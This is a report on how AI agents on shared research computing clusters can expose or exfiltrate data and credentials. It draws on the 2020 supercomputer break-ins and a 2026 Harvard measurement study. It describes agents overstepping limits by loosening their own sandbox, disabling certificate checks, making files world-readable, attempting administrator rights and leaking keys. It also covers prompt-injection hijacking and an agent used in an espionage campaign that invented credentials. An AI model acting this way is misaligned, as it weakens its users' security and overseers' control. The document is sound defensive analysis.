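# Unauthorised exfiltration of scientific data by AI agents on research computing clusters

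## Research clusters, AI agents and what counts as unauthorised exfiltration

A research cluster is a set of linked computers that researchers at one or more institutions share, with common storage and a queue for jobs. Scientists use clusters for calculations too large for a laptop, such as climate simulations or the analysis of thousands of genomes. This work is usually called high-performance computing, or HPC. Many researchers now also run AI agents on these machines. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, reading files, running commands and choosing its next step from the results. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a Harvard cluster measured in July 2026, users with agents were about a fifth of the observed population and submitted more than half of the jobs.

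An agent on a cluster normally works under the account of the person who started it, so it can read whatever that person can read. It also usually needs a network connection to reach its model. Together, this access and connection make exfiltration possible, which means moving data or credentials out of the place where they belong. A credential is a secret that proves identity to a system, such as a password, an access token or an SSH key (a file that lets its holder log in to a remote machine).

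### The parts of a cluster

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a cluster into four zones. Users enter through the access zone, whose main component is the login node, a shared machine where they edit files and submit jobs. The jobs run on compute nodes in the computing zone. A cluster may have a handful of these nodes or tens of thousands. Data is kept in the storage zone, on a shared file system that every node can reach. The management zone, which is closed to ordinary users, runs the scheduler, software such as the widely used Slurm that queues jobs and assigns machines to them.

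In the NIST design, only the access zone connects directly to outside networks, but real clusters can be more open. At the Kempner Institute, an AI research centre at Harvard, compute nodes have outbound internet access, so a running job can contact outside addresses by itself, according to the institute's handbook page *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*.

Many people share these resources. In the 26 days of the Harvard measurement, 1,611 users submitted jobs. File and directory permissions are the main protection for one user's files against access by another. They specify what the owner, a named group and everyone else may do with each file or directory. Guo and colleagues note that these permissions, together with the operating system's enforcement, are often the only boundaries between users. The permission check depends only on the account a command runs under, not on who or what issued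 the command or why.

### One task, from login to result

Suppose a researcher's job crashed overnight and she wants an agent to find out why. She logs in from her laptop with her SSH key or password, and the login node opens a session under her account. Centres differ on where the agent can run. *AI Agents on HPC*, Aalto Scientific Computing's guidance for the Triton cluster in Finland, describes several set-ups, including two in which the agent stays on the user's own computer and two in which it runs on the login node. The Kempner Institute does not allow agents on login nodes, so there she first asks the scheduler for a small allocation and then starts the agent on a compute node.

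To start the agent, the researcher needs a second credential, her login with the company that hosts the model. At the Kempner Institute, the tool saves that login in her home directory so that it works on every node and in later jobs. This puts another secret on the shared file system, where programs running under her account can access it.

From here on, an agent has two parts that run in different places. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, a page from the University of Southern California's computing centre, describes a command-line tool that runs on the cluster under the user's account and a model that runs in the provider's cloud. The tool sends text to the model through a network service called the model API. The model returns one proposed step, the tool carries it out on the node and sends back the result, and the loop repeats until the task is complete.

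When the agent reads the project folder, the file system checks the researcher's permissions, finds that she may read the files, and returns the contents. The agent needs no permission of its own. The tool then sends the provider what the model needs for its next step. According to USC CARC, this is the prompt, relevant file contents, command output and error messages, not the whole project. The same text may be sent more than once. In Claude Science, a research application from the AI company Anthropic, every request carries the conversation so far, including the contents of files the model has read, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*. Encryption protects the traffic in transit but also hides its contents from the computing centre's network monitors. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) make this problem central to their work on securing agents in *Attestation is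 All You Need*.

The agent finds that the job ran out of memory, so it writes a corrected job script and submits it. Slurm accepts the job under the researcher's account and deducts the computing time from her group's allocation. The script and the scheduler's reply also go to the provider. The job may start hours later, under her identity and perhaps with nobody watching. If its node has internet access, the job could also send data to an address unrelated to the model.

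When the job ends, the agent reads the output, including logs, error messages and perhaps the numbers the researcher hopes to publish. It opens the file with her permissions and sends the relevant text to the provider.

The agent never presents an identity of its own to the cluster. NERSC, the supercomputing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tells users that agents "have the same permissions that you do". *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, the rules of Purdue University's computing centre (RCAC), holds users responsible for an agent's commands as if they had typed them. The cluster's records also show the user's and the agent's activity under one account, so Zheng and colleagues had to infer which processes came from agents by checking whether they descended from a known agent program.

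The usual safety settings do little to limit what an agent can read, because they mostly guard against damage. An agent can leak data without changing any file. NERSC recommends a mode that confines an agent's changes to one working directory, but the agent can still read everything its user can. In the manual mode that the Kempner Institute suggests for first sessions, the agent asks before it edits a file but not before it reads one. Aalto Scientific Computing warns that selecting a project directory does not necessarily close off the home directory, with its API keys and SSH configuration. USC CARC's rules go further than most in one respect, by barring agents from reading private SSH keys.

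### What is at stake

Unpublished results are valuable because a group can lose priority or a patent if they leak. The Kempner Institute places most unpublished code, data and results at Level 2 on Harvard's data sensitivity scale, one level above public material. By default, cloud agents may handle only Level 1 material.

Clusters also hold data about people. Guo and colleagues mention personally identifiable information and patient health information, which can be subject to legal standards such as HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Genomic and clinical collections are often under controlled access, which means that the holder approves researchers for a stated purpose and they promise not to pass the data on. A commercial licence may restrict a dataset to one institution, and export-control law restricts which countries and foreign nationals may receive certain technical data. Code can represent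 years of a group's work, and it sometimes contains a password. A file's name, author and date can also reveal sensitive information.

Clusters also hold credentials. SSH keys give access to other machines, access tokens give access to code repositories and data archives, and API keys let the holder use a paid service at the owner's expense. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, guidance from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), advises users to keep an assistant out of any directory that contains login keys, tokens, passwords, or data under restriction or embargo.

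A credential can matter more than a dataset many millions of times its size. A private SSH key of a common modern type takes up about 400 bytes and fits easily into a single request to a model. A terabyte takes more than two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, and a transfer of that size is likely to show in traffic records. Whoever holds the key can copy the terabyte later, read files created after the theft, submit jobs, and try the key at other institutions where its owner has an account. The owner may not notice the theft because the original key stays in place.

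This advantage is limited, because a stolen key is much less useful at a centre that requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. An owner who learns of the theft can also replace the key, which isn't possible with a patient's genome.

### The threat model

Security specialists describe such a problem in a threat model, a structured account of what needs protection (the assets), who or what might cause harm (the actors), how they gain access to the system (the entry points), how data gets out, what follows from the loss, and which defences are in place. A threat model for the debugging session above might look like this.

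| Part of the model | In the debugging session |
|---|---|
| Assets | The project's data and code, the researcher's other projects, her keys and tokens |
| Actors | The researcher, colleagues with access, an intruder with a stolen login, an outsider who can influence what the agent reads, the agent itself |
| Entry points | A stolen credential; a job log, result file, tool description or shared scratch directory that the agent will read |
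| Routes out | The model API, other internet connections from a node, a code repository, a shared directory from which someone else collects the data |
| Consequences | Lost priority, harm to patients or research participants, breach of a licence, further break-ins with the stolen credentials |
| Defences | Login checks, file permissions, separation between users, network monitoring, limits on the agent |

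The exercise is useful largely because it makes assumptions explicit. An attacker with administrator rights can copy everything on a cluster with or without an agent, so a demonstration that starts from such rights reveals nothing particular to agents. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, therefore assumes that the attacker has no administrator access, cannot alter the model, and can only influence content that the agent will read, run or receive in its normal work.

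The established defences remain necessary under these assumptions. NIST continues to develop them, and Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) have adapted 60 controls from its general catalogue for clusters. Li argues that these defences operate at the wrong boundary for this problem. Login checks verify who the user is, file permissions determine what the account may open, and the scheduler's accounts show how much computing time it used, but none of them records what the researcher asked the agent to do. Li bases this argument on how the controls work and reports no attack success rates, so it does not show how often the gap would lead to a loss.

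### Three tests of authorisation

Whether a transfer is unauthorised depends on whose authority counts. Under an account test, an action is authorised if the user's account permissions allow it. Clusters apply this test automatically. Under a task test, an action is authorised if the assigned work needs it. The files, tools and destinations that a task needs make up its task scope, which is usually narrower than what the account can access. Under an owner test, whoever controls the data, such as a hospital, company or funder, decides, and a licence, agreement or law sets the terms.

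Li describes a case in which the tests give different results. A user asks an agent to diagnose a failed job in project A. The user also belongs to project B, and the agent reads B's files. This passes the account test, because the operating system records a legitimate member of project B opening that project's data. It fails the task test, because the agent doesn't need those files to diagnose the failed job.

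The owner's answer depends on what project B holds and where the contents go. If the files are public, nobody has grounds to object. If they are patient records under an agreement that names the user, she may read them herself. But an agent that uses a hosted model sends text from the files it reads out of the cluster to the model's provider, and the agreement may well not cover the provider. If the model ran on the cluster's own machines, the text would stay there, and the same read would breach only the task scope.

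The tests can also conflict in the opposite direction. Even with no attacker involved, an agent may read only project A, as its user's task requires, and still break the owner's terms because project A contains unpublished Level 2 data and the university has no suitable contract with the provider. NERSC's rules cover both this failure and overreach. They forbid users from giving agents prohibited data and agents from acting outside the approved project scope.

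The task test is the hardest of the three to state in advance. The crash in project A might come from a software library that the researcher keeps in project B's folder, and nobody may know that until the agent has looked there. Li lists how users should specify task scope in exploratory work as an open problem. Some boundaries narrower than the account's permissions are still practical. At USC CARC, a check blocks destructive commands aimed at another group's project directory "even when Unix permissions would have allowed it". That rule concerns deletion, and a similar rule for reading would have to allow for the many legitimate reasons to look at shared files.

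It makes sense to call a transfer unauthorised if it fails any one of the tests, and to name the test it fails, because the remedies differ. If the transfer exceeds the account's limits, the permissions are probably faulty. If it falls outside the agent's task, the agent should have less access than its user. If the owner's terms forbid it, the institution has to keep the data away from the hosted model or obtain a contract that covers the transfer. Failures also vary in seriousness, and an agent that accesses a public dataset outside its task harms nobody.

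### Four routes to a loss

Data can leave a cluster without permission by four routes, which differ in who, if anyone, wants it to leave.

A person may deliberately use an agent to steal data. An intruder with a stolen credential, or an insider with a legitimate one, logs in and sets the agent to search for files worth taking. This kind of theft is older than agents, but an agent can search faster and for longer. Li and colleagues give this route little attention because, they argue, authentication blocks rogue agents and authorisation constrains hostile ones. Those controls work against an agent without credentials, but not against one using a stolen login or an insider's account that already has access to the data.

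An outsider may instead hijack an honest user's agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in a log, a data file or a tool's output that the agent treats as an instruction. Li calls the result a hijacked authorised agent. Its credentials are valid and the account permits each of its commands, but it no longer serves its user's task.

An agent can also exceed its task even when no outsider is involved. When it meets an obstacle such as a permission error, it may remove the safeguard instead of fixing the cause. Zheng and colleagues observed agents making files accessible to every user of the system, switching off the checks that confirm a server's identity, and loosening their own sandbox, which limits what a process can see and do. None of these acts is exfiltration, but each makes it easier. The evidence comes from process records, so it does not establish how many of these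 commands a user had requested or approved.

Carelessness accounts for the remaining losses. A user points a cloud agent at a folder of patient data without considering that the provider will receive it, or an agent puts an access token into a command line, where other users of the login node can see it. Zheng and colleagues counted 127 exposed API keys in three weeks and found a server that opened the cluster to the public internet without a password. They do not report that anyone misused the keys. But anyone who finds a working token in a readable log can log in with it, so a careless leak can give an intruder the credential needed to begin an attack.

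## The 2020 break-ins at European supercomputers

In May 2020, computing centres across Europe closed their research clusters after intruders logged in with credentials stolen from scientists. The break-ins predate AI agents and show how much a thief could already do with one researcher's account. Some centres responded by adopting login checks that still matter on clusters where agents now run.

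### A week of closures

The team behind ARCHER, then the UK's main academic supercomputer, disabled access on 11 May because of a "security exploitation" on its login nodes, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Hits ARCHER Supercomputer in UK* (2020). Jobs already running or queued went ahead, but users could not log in or submit new ones. The team soon called the incident "a major issue across the academic community", in a notice that Bitdefender quoted.

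By 14 May, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich had closed all its systems to outside access, according to LMU Munich's user notice *NOTE* (2020). TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reported that Jülich shut down three systems and Dresden one. Patrick Beuth, a journalist at *Der Spiegel*, counted at least nine German supercomputers under attack, six of them offline, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*.

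Some centres closed only as a precaution, so a count of closed machines overstates the number of known break-ins. Staff took Isambard, a regional British machine, offline but found no evidence that anyone had got in, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). Göttingen's centre also found no traces of a break-in and stayed open, according to GWDG's *Information*. The Flemish centres saw nothing abnormal either, but still planned to revoke every SSH key uploaded before 20 May, according to VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020).

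Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, describes the response he led at the University of Bath, whose cluster, Balena, had 400 users. Late on 11 May, a colleague forwarded a warning about ARCHER under an uninformative subject line. The Bath team blocked outgoing connections from Balena almost 19 hours later. Later that evening, Davenport approved an email telling the national response team that intruders had reached the cluster. The next morning the email had still not arrived, and he discovered that a spam filter was catching the incident emails. The Bath team took Balena offline that afternoon, 40 hours after the first warning. They later dated the start of the attack to 3 May, eight days before anyone at Bath knew of it.

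### From one centre to the next

SSH keys come in pairs. A user keeps the private key and copies the public key to every machine she wants to log in to. A passphrase can protect the private key, but the administrators of those machines cannot tell whether she has set one.

Researchers often hold accounts at several centres, because they start on a university cluster and move on to regional and national machines. SSH keeps a list of the machines a user has contacted, and many users save a configuration file with the account name and key for each. Davenport describes these two files as exactly what an attacker would want. An intruder who can read one home directory may find a usable key, along with the address and account name for another cluster.

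The intruders apparently took advantage of this. LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, said in *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (LRZ, 2020) that they had hijacked user accounts, jumped from local computers to the supercomputer and then moved from centre to centre. The incident team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research computing centres, likewise described an attacker "hopping from one victim to another", in an analysis quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. The origin of the first stolen keys is less certain. Cado Security, a British company, said the credentials belonged to universities in Canada, China and Poland, according to Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks*. But EGI's team could not confirm how they were stolen, according to WeLiveSecurity (2020).

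On some machines the intruders gained more access than the stolen account allowed. On 13 May, Bath received a message reporting that an intruder at another British centre had used a hidden file to gain root privileges, which give full control of a machine. A second file was probably a toolkit for altering logs. RHRK, the computing centre in Kaiserslautern, told administrators in *World-wide attack on HPC infrastructure* (2020) to check for a hidden file with the same name as the first. The shared filename is stronger evidence of a link between the British and German cases than their timing.

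Nobody has publicly settled how the intruders gained these privileges. Cado named a vulnerability catalogued in 2019, which timely updates might have fixed. Davenport thinks the intruders used a flaw that defenders did not yet know about, and he said in 2026 that the wider community still had no answer.

### What the intruders wanted

Many headlines blamed cryptocurrency mining, in which someone uses a machine's processors to earn digital money. The evidence came mainly from EGI, which analysed two incidents in which the attacker had used the machines for mining. EGI said the two might or might not be related. Kranzlmüller would not extend that explanation to the other centres, calling it one of several "mere theories", along with the suspicion that the intruders wanted Covid-19 research. Davenport suspected that the mining was camouflage.

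It is also unclear whether the intruders took research data. Davenport told his university on 19 May that there was no evidence "either way". In early June, investigators in Bavaria were still asking whether anyone had stolen or falsified data, according to LRZ (2020). Because the intruders may have edited the logs, a lack of evidence is a weak reason to think they took nothing.

Kranzlmüller said that LRZ monitored its systems constantly and would notice a sudden rise in power use or a large unannounced transfer. Such monitoring can detect mining and bulk copying, but it would probably miss the theft of an SSH key, which the intruders needed to reach more systems.

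Recovery took from days to months. Bath reopened Balena on 22 May, nine days after closing it, without knowing which flaw the intruders had used. LRZ's systems were still cut off from the network on 1 June. The centre planned to readmit users with new passwords and keys, and only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. so that staff could watch more closely. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) reopened its two clusters in mid-June but at first banned SSH keys, which broke automated workflows. It lifted the last restrictions in August (KIT, 2020).

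### Later thefts

Stolen keys were again involved in a large intrusion in November 2026, six years after the European break-ins, at Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that once ranked as the world's fastest. Intruders entered its network through a public dashboard between 10 and 13 November and may have taken the personal data of more than 4,000 users, according to *Japan's most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* (Haslam, 2026). RIKEN, the research institute that runs Fugaku, then disclosed the theft of 430 private keys, according to *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей* (ServerNews, 2026). Of these keys, 233 had no passphrase, and someone had already tried some of the stolen credentials on outside systems. RIKEN took Fugaku offline and still did not know what else had left the network, according to *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku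 supercomputer* (Udinmwen, 2026).

A much larger theft has been alleged but not confirmed. In April 2026, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, by Yee for CNN, reported that a hacker was offering more than 10 petabytes of data, apparently from the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin. According to Goel (2026), in *China's supercomputing centre may have suffered major data breach*, the hacker got in through a compromised remote-access service and spent about six months copying files over several channels at once. Copying that much in six months would require an average of about five gigabits per second. If the claim is true, the centre missed the kind of traffic that Kranzlmüller expected his staff to notice. Experts who saw samples for CNN thought they came from the centre, but Tom's Hardware described the incident as unverified.

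### Which defences would have stopped the attack

The most direct defence against a stolen key is multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity. Under Karlsruhe's system, a user with an SSH key must also enter a one-time code from a device or app, at most once an hour. An intruder with only the key would have failed at the login node. The same check at every centre would have stopped intruders from moving between centres, even if they had already stolen users' keys from one of them.

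This protection makes some scientific work harder. British research-software staff asked in May 2020 whether it was "overkill", because workflow tools and large data transfers reuse a connection without asking the user to log in again. They still judged it a reasonable way to stop intruders from spreading, since so many researchers have accounts on several systems. Karlsruhe compromised by exempting keys for automated work, provided that each key can run only one command and staff have approved it. A second factor also does not protect a session that its owner has already opened.

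The four-zone design in NIST's 2024 guide would have taken effect later in the attack, because the intruders entered through login nodes, which have to admit anyone who appears to be a user. The design closes the management zone to ordinary users, so a stolen account alone would not have given access to the scheduler's controls. Mining software on the compute nodes could not have contacted its operators directly, and stolen files would have had to leave through the access zone, where staff can watch the traffic. Preventing the jump to another centre also requires limiting outgoing connections from the login nodes, which Bath did as its first emergency measure. NIST's 2026 controls provide a more detailed checklist, but centres still have to decide how much outside access their users need.

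MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, limits what one account can reach inside the cluster. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes a system on which users cannot observe or interact with one another unless they belong to the same approved project.

Linux normally lets every user see everyone else's running programs and the commands that started them. Lincoln hides these to keep users separate, which would protect an access token that an agent had carelessly put into a command. The scheduler also hides other people's jobs and gives each compute node to one user at a time. Users can open an SSH session on a compute node only while they have a job running there.

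Lincoln's file rules are stricter than those on most clusters. Users can share files only through project groups, whose leaders approve each member. The operating system blocks any command to give everyone access to a file, even if the file's owner issues it. Zheng and colleagues saw agents on the Harvard cluster issue such commands, which Lincoln's rule would have stopped.

On the internal network, a firewall checks which user owns the program at each end of a new connection. It allows the connection if one user owns both programs or if the two owners share a suitable group. Each graphics processor serves one user at a time. Its memory keeps the previous job's data, so the centre clears it before the next user's job starts.

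In 2020, these measures would have kept an intruder with one stolen account out of other people's files, including any keys colleagues had left readable. The account's own keys would still have been exposed. The operating system enforces most of the separation, so an intruder who gained root privileges could have overridden much of it. Keeping intruders from gaining root depends on fixing software flaws quickly, which is difficult on a cluster. At Bath, jobs could run for a week, and staff updated the machine about once a year. If Davenport is right that the flaw was unknown at the time, faster updates would not have helped.

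### An intruder with an agent

An intruder with a stolen account has to search its files, work out which other machines the owner uses and decide what is worth taking. An AI agent could do this for many accounts at once. It could also interpret material that a simple script can't, such as a lab's informal notes on how to reach its data archive.

Agents may also make stolen research more useful. Kranzlmüller doubted that the 2020 intruders wanted Covid-19 results, partly because the algorithms and data were so specialised that outsiders would struggle to use them. An agent that can read a group's code and documentation alongside its data weakens this protection. The volume of data has also been an obstacle. A researcher whom CNN interviewed about Tianjin said that state intelligence agencies were best equipped to process such a large collection. If an agent picked out the valuable files first,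 a thief would need to copy far less, and the transfer would be harder to spot.

The best-known report of intruders using an agent is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025. The company said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including collecting credentials, using them to reach further systems and sorting stolen data by value. People stepped in at a handful of decision points. Anthropic also reported that the agent sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret.

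Some security researchers doubted the account because Anthropic did not publish technical traces that other defenders could check. The estimate of the agent's share also relies on the company's own records. The report is reasonable evidence that intruders have tried this method, but it does not show how well an agent would perform on a research cluster.

Much of this supports the view that the threat is old and that agents only make it faster. A second authentication factor blocks a stolen key whether a person or an agent uses it. Speed would have mattered little in the first days at Bath, since the intruders had more than a week before anyone was looking for them. It would have mattered more after the warning arrived, because an agent could have tried every key it found at every centre on the owner's list in the 19 hours before the team blocked outgoing connections. A faster intruder therefore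 does more harm to centres that rely on people to coordinate a response by email than to centres that block the login.

Using an agent also has drawbacks for the intruder. An agent that invents credentials causes failed logins, which monitoring can detect, and the company that hosts the model may notice the activity and close the account. But on a cluster where many researchers use agents, traffic to a model provider looks normal. A stolen account may also include a saved login for a hosted model, which would let the intruder run an agent at the victim's expense.

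The "only faster" view does not fit the case where an outsider hijacks an authorised agent, because the outsider needs no stolen credential and never faces the login check. Li points out that separation between users does not help either, because the agent misbehaves within a single user's session.

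## What coding agents did on Harvard's cluster in July 2026

From 7 July to 1 August 2026, Zheng and colleagues recorded activity on the cluster run by Harvard's research computing group, FASRC. The cluster has more than 1,740 compute nodes, and its 1,611 active users submitted 7,088,836 jobs in that time. The researchers mainly wanted to know how agents strain machines built for people, but their records also show how agents expose credentials and weaken safeguards during ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

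### Separating agents from people

Because agents and people share accounts, the researchers identified agents' commands by tracing each command back through the programs that started it. If Claude Code starts a shell and the shell starts a file search, the search descends from Claude Code. A monitor on the login nodes checked the running programs five times a second and recorded what had started each one. The researchers labelled a program agent-driven if it descended from an agent they recognised, and human-driven if it descended from a terminal session with no agent above it. They left out programs that fitted neither description.

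The method misses programs that start and finish between two checks, although the researchers do not think this biases their results. The monitor also covered only login nodes, so it could not detect the commands of an agent on a compute node, which is where the Kempner Institute tells its users to run agents. It also would not detect an agent on a user's laptop. *Hello Computer*, a talk from Purdue's computing centre (Lentner, 2026), describes a tool server that runs on the user's own machine and sends an agent's commands to the cluster over SSH, so they arrive with no agent program above them in the process tree.

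Tracing descent could also err in the other direction, by attributing a person's commands to an agent. Cursor, one of the agents in the study, is a code editor with its own terminal, where a person can type commands too.

A home-made agent is even harder to identify, because it isn't on any list of known agents. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compared the traces that two agents left on a Windows computer. Claude Code left six kinds of evidence, including its installation records, settings and history. A short Python script that did the same work left two kinds: a connection to a model provider and a command shell.

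A computing centre could instead look for programs that behave like agents. Canale and Soulis tested two simple rules that flag programs which keep an internet connection open while running commands. Both rules wrongly flagged every "behavioural twin", their term for the same program as an agent but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Their own detector also checks which service a program contacts. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs, but it detected an intermittently active agent in only about one scan in three. The test shows ways such detectors can fail, but it used 12 synthetic agents on one workstation, so it can't show how often they would fail in practice. The simple rules would probably also flag ordinary programs on a cluster, where scientists' own scripts download data and launch programs for hours.

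For these reasons, the Harvard count of agent users is more likely to be too low than too high.

### The scale of agent activity

People who ran agents made up 19.5% of the observed users but accounted for 55.8% of submitted jobs, 29.1% of CPU time and 42.7% of GPU time. The paper's abstract attributes this work to users running agents, while its main text attributes it to the agents themselves. The agents' own share may be lower, because people who use agents may also submit jobs by hand.

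| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commands a minute (median) | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Time to revise and resubmit a job (median) | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| File-reading and editing commands per 100 job submissions | 432.7 | 15.4 |
| Forced deletions per user who made any | 100.7 | 17.8 |
| Age of processes (median) | 7.5 days | 3.6 days |

Agents issued a median of about 210 commands an hour, compared with about ten for people. They also worked through nights and weekends. Approving every command would have left a user little time for anything else, so many commands probably ran without anyone reading them first.

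Per user, agents walked through directory trees about eight times as often as people did. They explore widely to find what they need, and they read files in small pieces because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An intruder looking for credentials would search in much the same way, so heavy searching is a poor sign of theft on a cluster where agents are common.

The true difference in reading may be larger. Canale and Soulis point out that some agents' tools run inside the agent's own process and start no shell, so a monitor that watches for new programs cannot detect what they do. The process records also do not include the files' contents, so they cannot show whether agents sent their providers data above the permitted Level 1.

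### Where the keys ended up

The researchers found 127 API keys in three weeks, and these could have leaked in several places. An access token that an agent writes into a command is visible while the command runs, and it may remain afterwards in the shell history, a job script or a log on the shared file system.

According to Red Hat, an administrator can change a Linux setting to hide command lines from other users, much as Prout and colleagues do at Lincoln Laboratory. But the setting does not protect the copies in logs and histories, which anyone with permission to read those files can still see.

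Agents also copy secrets from place to place. *Soei* (2026), a paper on keeping records of agents' work, analyses five months of one developer's agent logs. Strings that looked like credentials appeared in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of those records were the developer's prompts. The rest were messages the agent wrote or commands it prepared. The 208 most certain matches came from five tokens, so a single secret can appear many times in a log.

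A secret can enter an agent's transcript, the running record of a session that goes to the model provider, without anyone mentioning it to the agent. *SlotGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to hide private text from model providers, describes a debugging session in which a command listed the running programs. One program had a key in its command line, so the key became part of the transcript. On a login node with the default Linux setting, the same listing would include other users' commands, so one researcher's agent could send a colleague's key to an outside company. The login-node example is a deduction from how the systems work, not a recorded case.

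Zheng and colleagues report no theft or misuse of the keys. They do not break the figure down by user or location, or say how many keys still worked and what those keys gave access to. They disclosed the security problems they found but do not describe what happened afterwards.

The harm an exposed key can do depends partly on how soon someone cancels it. Lentner regards leaked keys as a familiar risk that centres can contain by limiting what each credential can do and replacing credentials regularly. He thinks agents speed up errors but don't make them larger. His remedy is sound, but people often neglect it. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that more than 64% of credentials confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2026.

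### An open server and weaker safeguards

Zheng and colleagues explain how an agent can expose a server by accident, which may be how the one they found came to be open to the internet. For example, a user might ask the agent to "serve the results", and the agent might start Jupyter, a program for running code through a web browser, with settings that let other machines connect.

Such a server may be a more serious problem than a leaked key. Anyone who reaches an unprotected Jupyter server can usually run code as the person who started it, without any credential. This bypasses the login check, so the one-time codes that some centres adopted after 2020 would not help. A firewall at the edge of the cluster could still block the connection if it refuses all incoming traffic that the centre has not approved.

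Other shortcuts weakened protection inside the cluster. If an agent made a file of unpublished data or keys readable by every account, any other user, or an intruder with one stolen account, could copy it without breaking a rule that the operating system enforces, so the theft would leave no sign of a break-in.

Agents switched off the certificate checks that verify a server's identity. Someone able to intercept the connection could then pose as a download site, collect any token the agent sent, or return altered code. Agents also ran downloaded scripts before anyone could have read them, and tried to rerun failed commands with administrator rights. Ordinary users of a shared cluster normally lack those rights, so such attempts should fail.

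The paper does not count these actions, and one alarming example may be rare among millions of commands. It does count forced file deletions, which agents carried out 23,655 times and people 5,458 times. But agents issue far more commands of every kind, so these totals do not show that agents are more reckless per command. Zheng and colleagues still want the system to enforce limits at a level below the agent, because agents tend to work around restrictions.

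### Code and extensions from outside

Among agent users, 77.2% fetched something from outside the cluster through the login nodes, and 13.1% did so more than a hundred times. Most of this traffic was for software. Of all agent users, 58.1% copied code from a hosting site or installed packages, 37.5% made other downloads, and only 15.6% ran a web search. Fetched text can contain instructions aimed at the agent, and on this cluster those instructions are more likely to be in a setup guide than in a search result.

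The downloads also make it difficult to close the cluster's outgoing connections. Scientists need packages, and the sites that supply code often also accept uploads. GitGuardian describes how thieves exploited this in a campaign called Shai-Hulud, which spread through the software supply chain and stole credentials from the machines it infected. The thieves uploaded the credentials to GitHub repositories created with their victims' own tokens. GitGuardian examined data from 6,943 compromised machines and found 33,185 different secrets. These were developers' computers and automated build servers, not research clusters. But on a cluster where agents contact code hosts all day, another connection to GitHub would attract little attention.

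Among agent users, 16.3% ran extensions. These include skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task, and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. Skills and plugins were the most common, at 8.7%, while 3.2% ran a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An extension acts under the user's identity, so third-party code in it can reach the user's projects and submit jobs. Li notes that trust in such tools on clusters often rests on a mix of site policy and local convention.

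Extensions need their own credentials, and popular setup guides told users to put keys directly into MCP configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. Scanning for secrets may not catch every leak. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that existing detectors look for secrets in source code. A skill can also hold a credential in plain-language instructions, or print one to the screen, which adds it to the text that the model reads.

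### Do agents leak more than people?

The Harvard data are not enough to answer this question, because the published results include no count of keys exposed by people working without agents. Researchers were putting passwords into scripts long before agents arrived.

Counting the keys exposed by people working without agents would not be enough to show whether agents expose more, because, as the researchers acknowledge, agent users and other users are different populations. People who adopt agents early may also work more with machine learning and online services, and so have more keys that could be exposed. A better test would follow the same users before and after they adopted agents, and count exposed keys per thousand commands. It would also have to separate keys that the agent exposed from those that the user had already left in a file.

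Studies of public code do include a human baseline, but their results conflict. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, from December 2024 to July 2025. Patterns that looked like a credential written into the code appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. GitGuardian, by contrast, found a leak rate of 3.2% for commits (saved changes) made with Claude Code in 2025, compared with 1.5% for all public commits.

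Part of the disagreement comes from grouping different products together. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code had a rate of 3.3%, above the human figure, while Cursor and OpenAI's Codex were both at 0.5%. But the Claude Code figure represents only about eight of 241 pull requests. Claude Code's pull requests also had a median of 495 changed lines, against 52 for people's, and a longer change has more room for a mistake. Kraishan's method matches patterns in the text and does not check whether a credential works. GitGuardian's baseline covers all public commits, whose authors and projects may differ greatly from those that use Claude Code. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept and publish.

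Claude Code's higher rates are relevant because it also had the largest share of agent users at Harvard, but the versions in use in July 2026 were newer than those in either study. Public code also differs from activity on a cluster because someone may review a pull request before it is merged, while few people review a shell history or a job log. The studies of public code therefore give little reason to assume that agents are either safer or more dangerous than people on a cluster.

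### One account for two actors

When a key appears in a log, the centre may be unable to tell whether the user or the agent put it there. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to prove their identity, lists this lack of attribution as one of four weaknesses it identifies in five security incidents.

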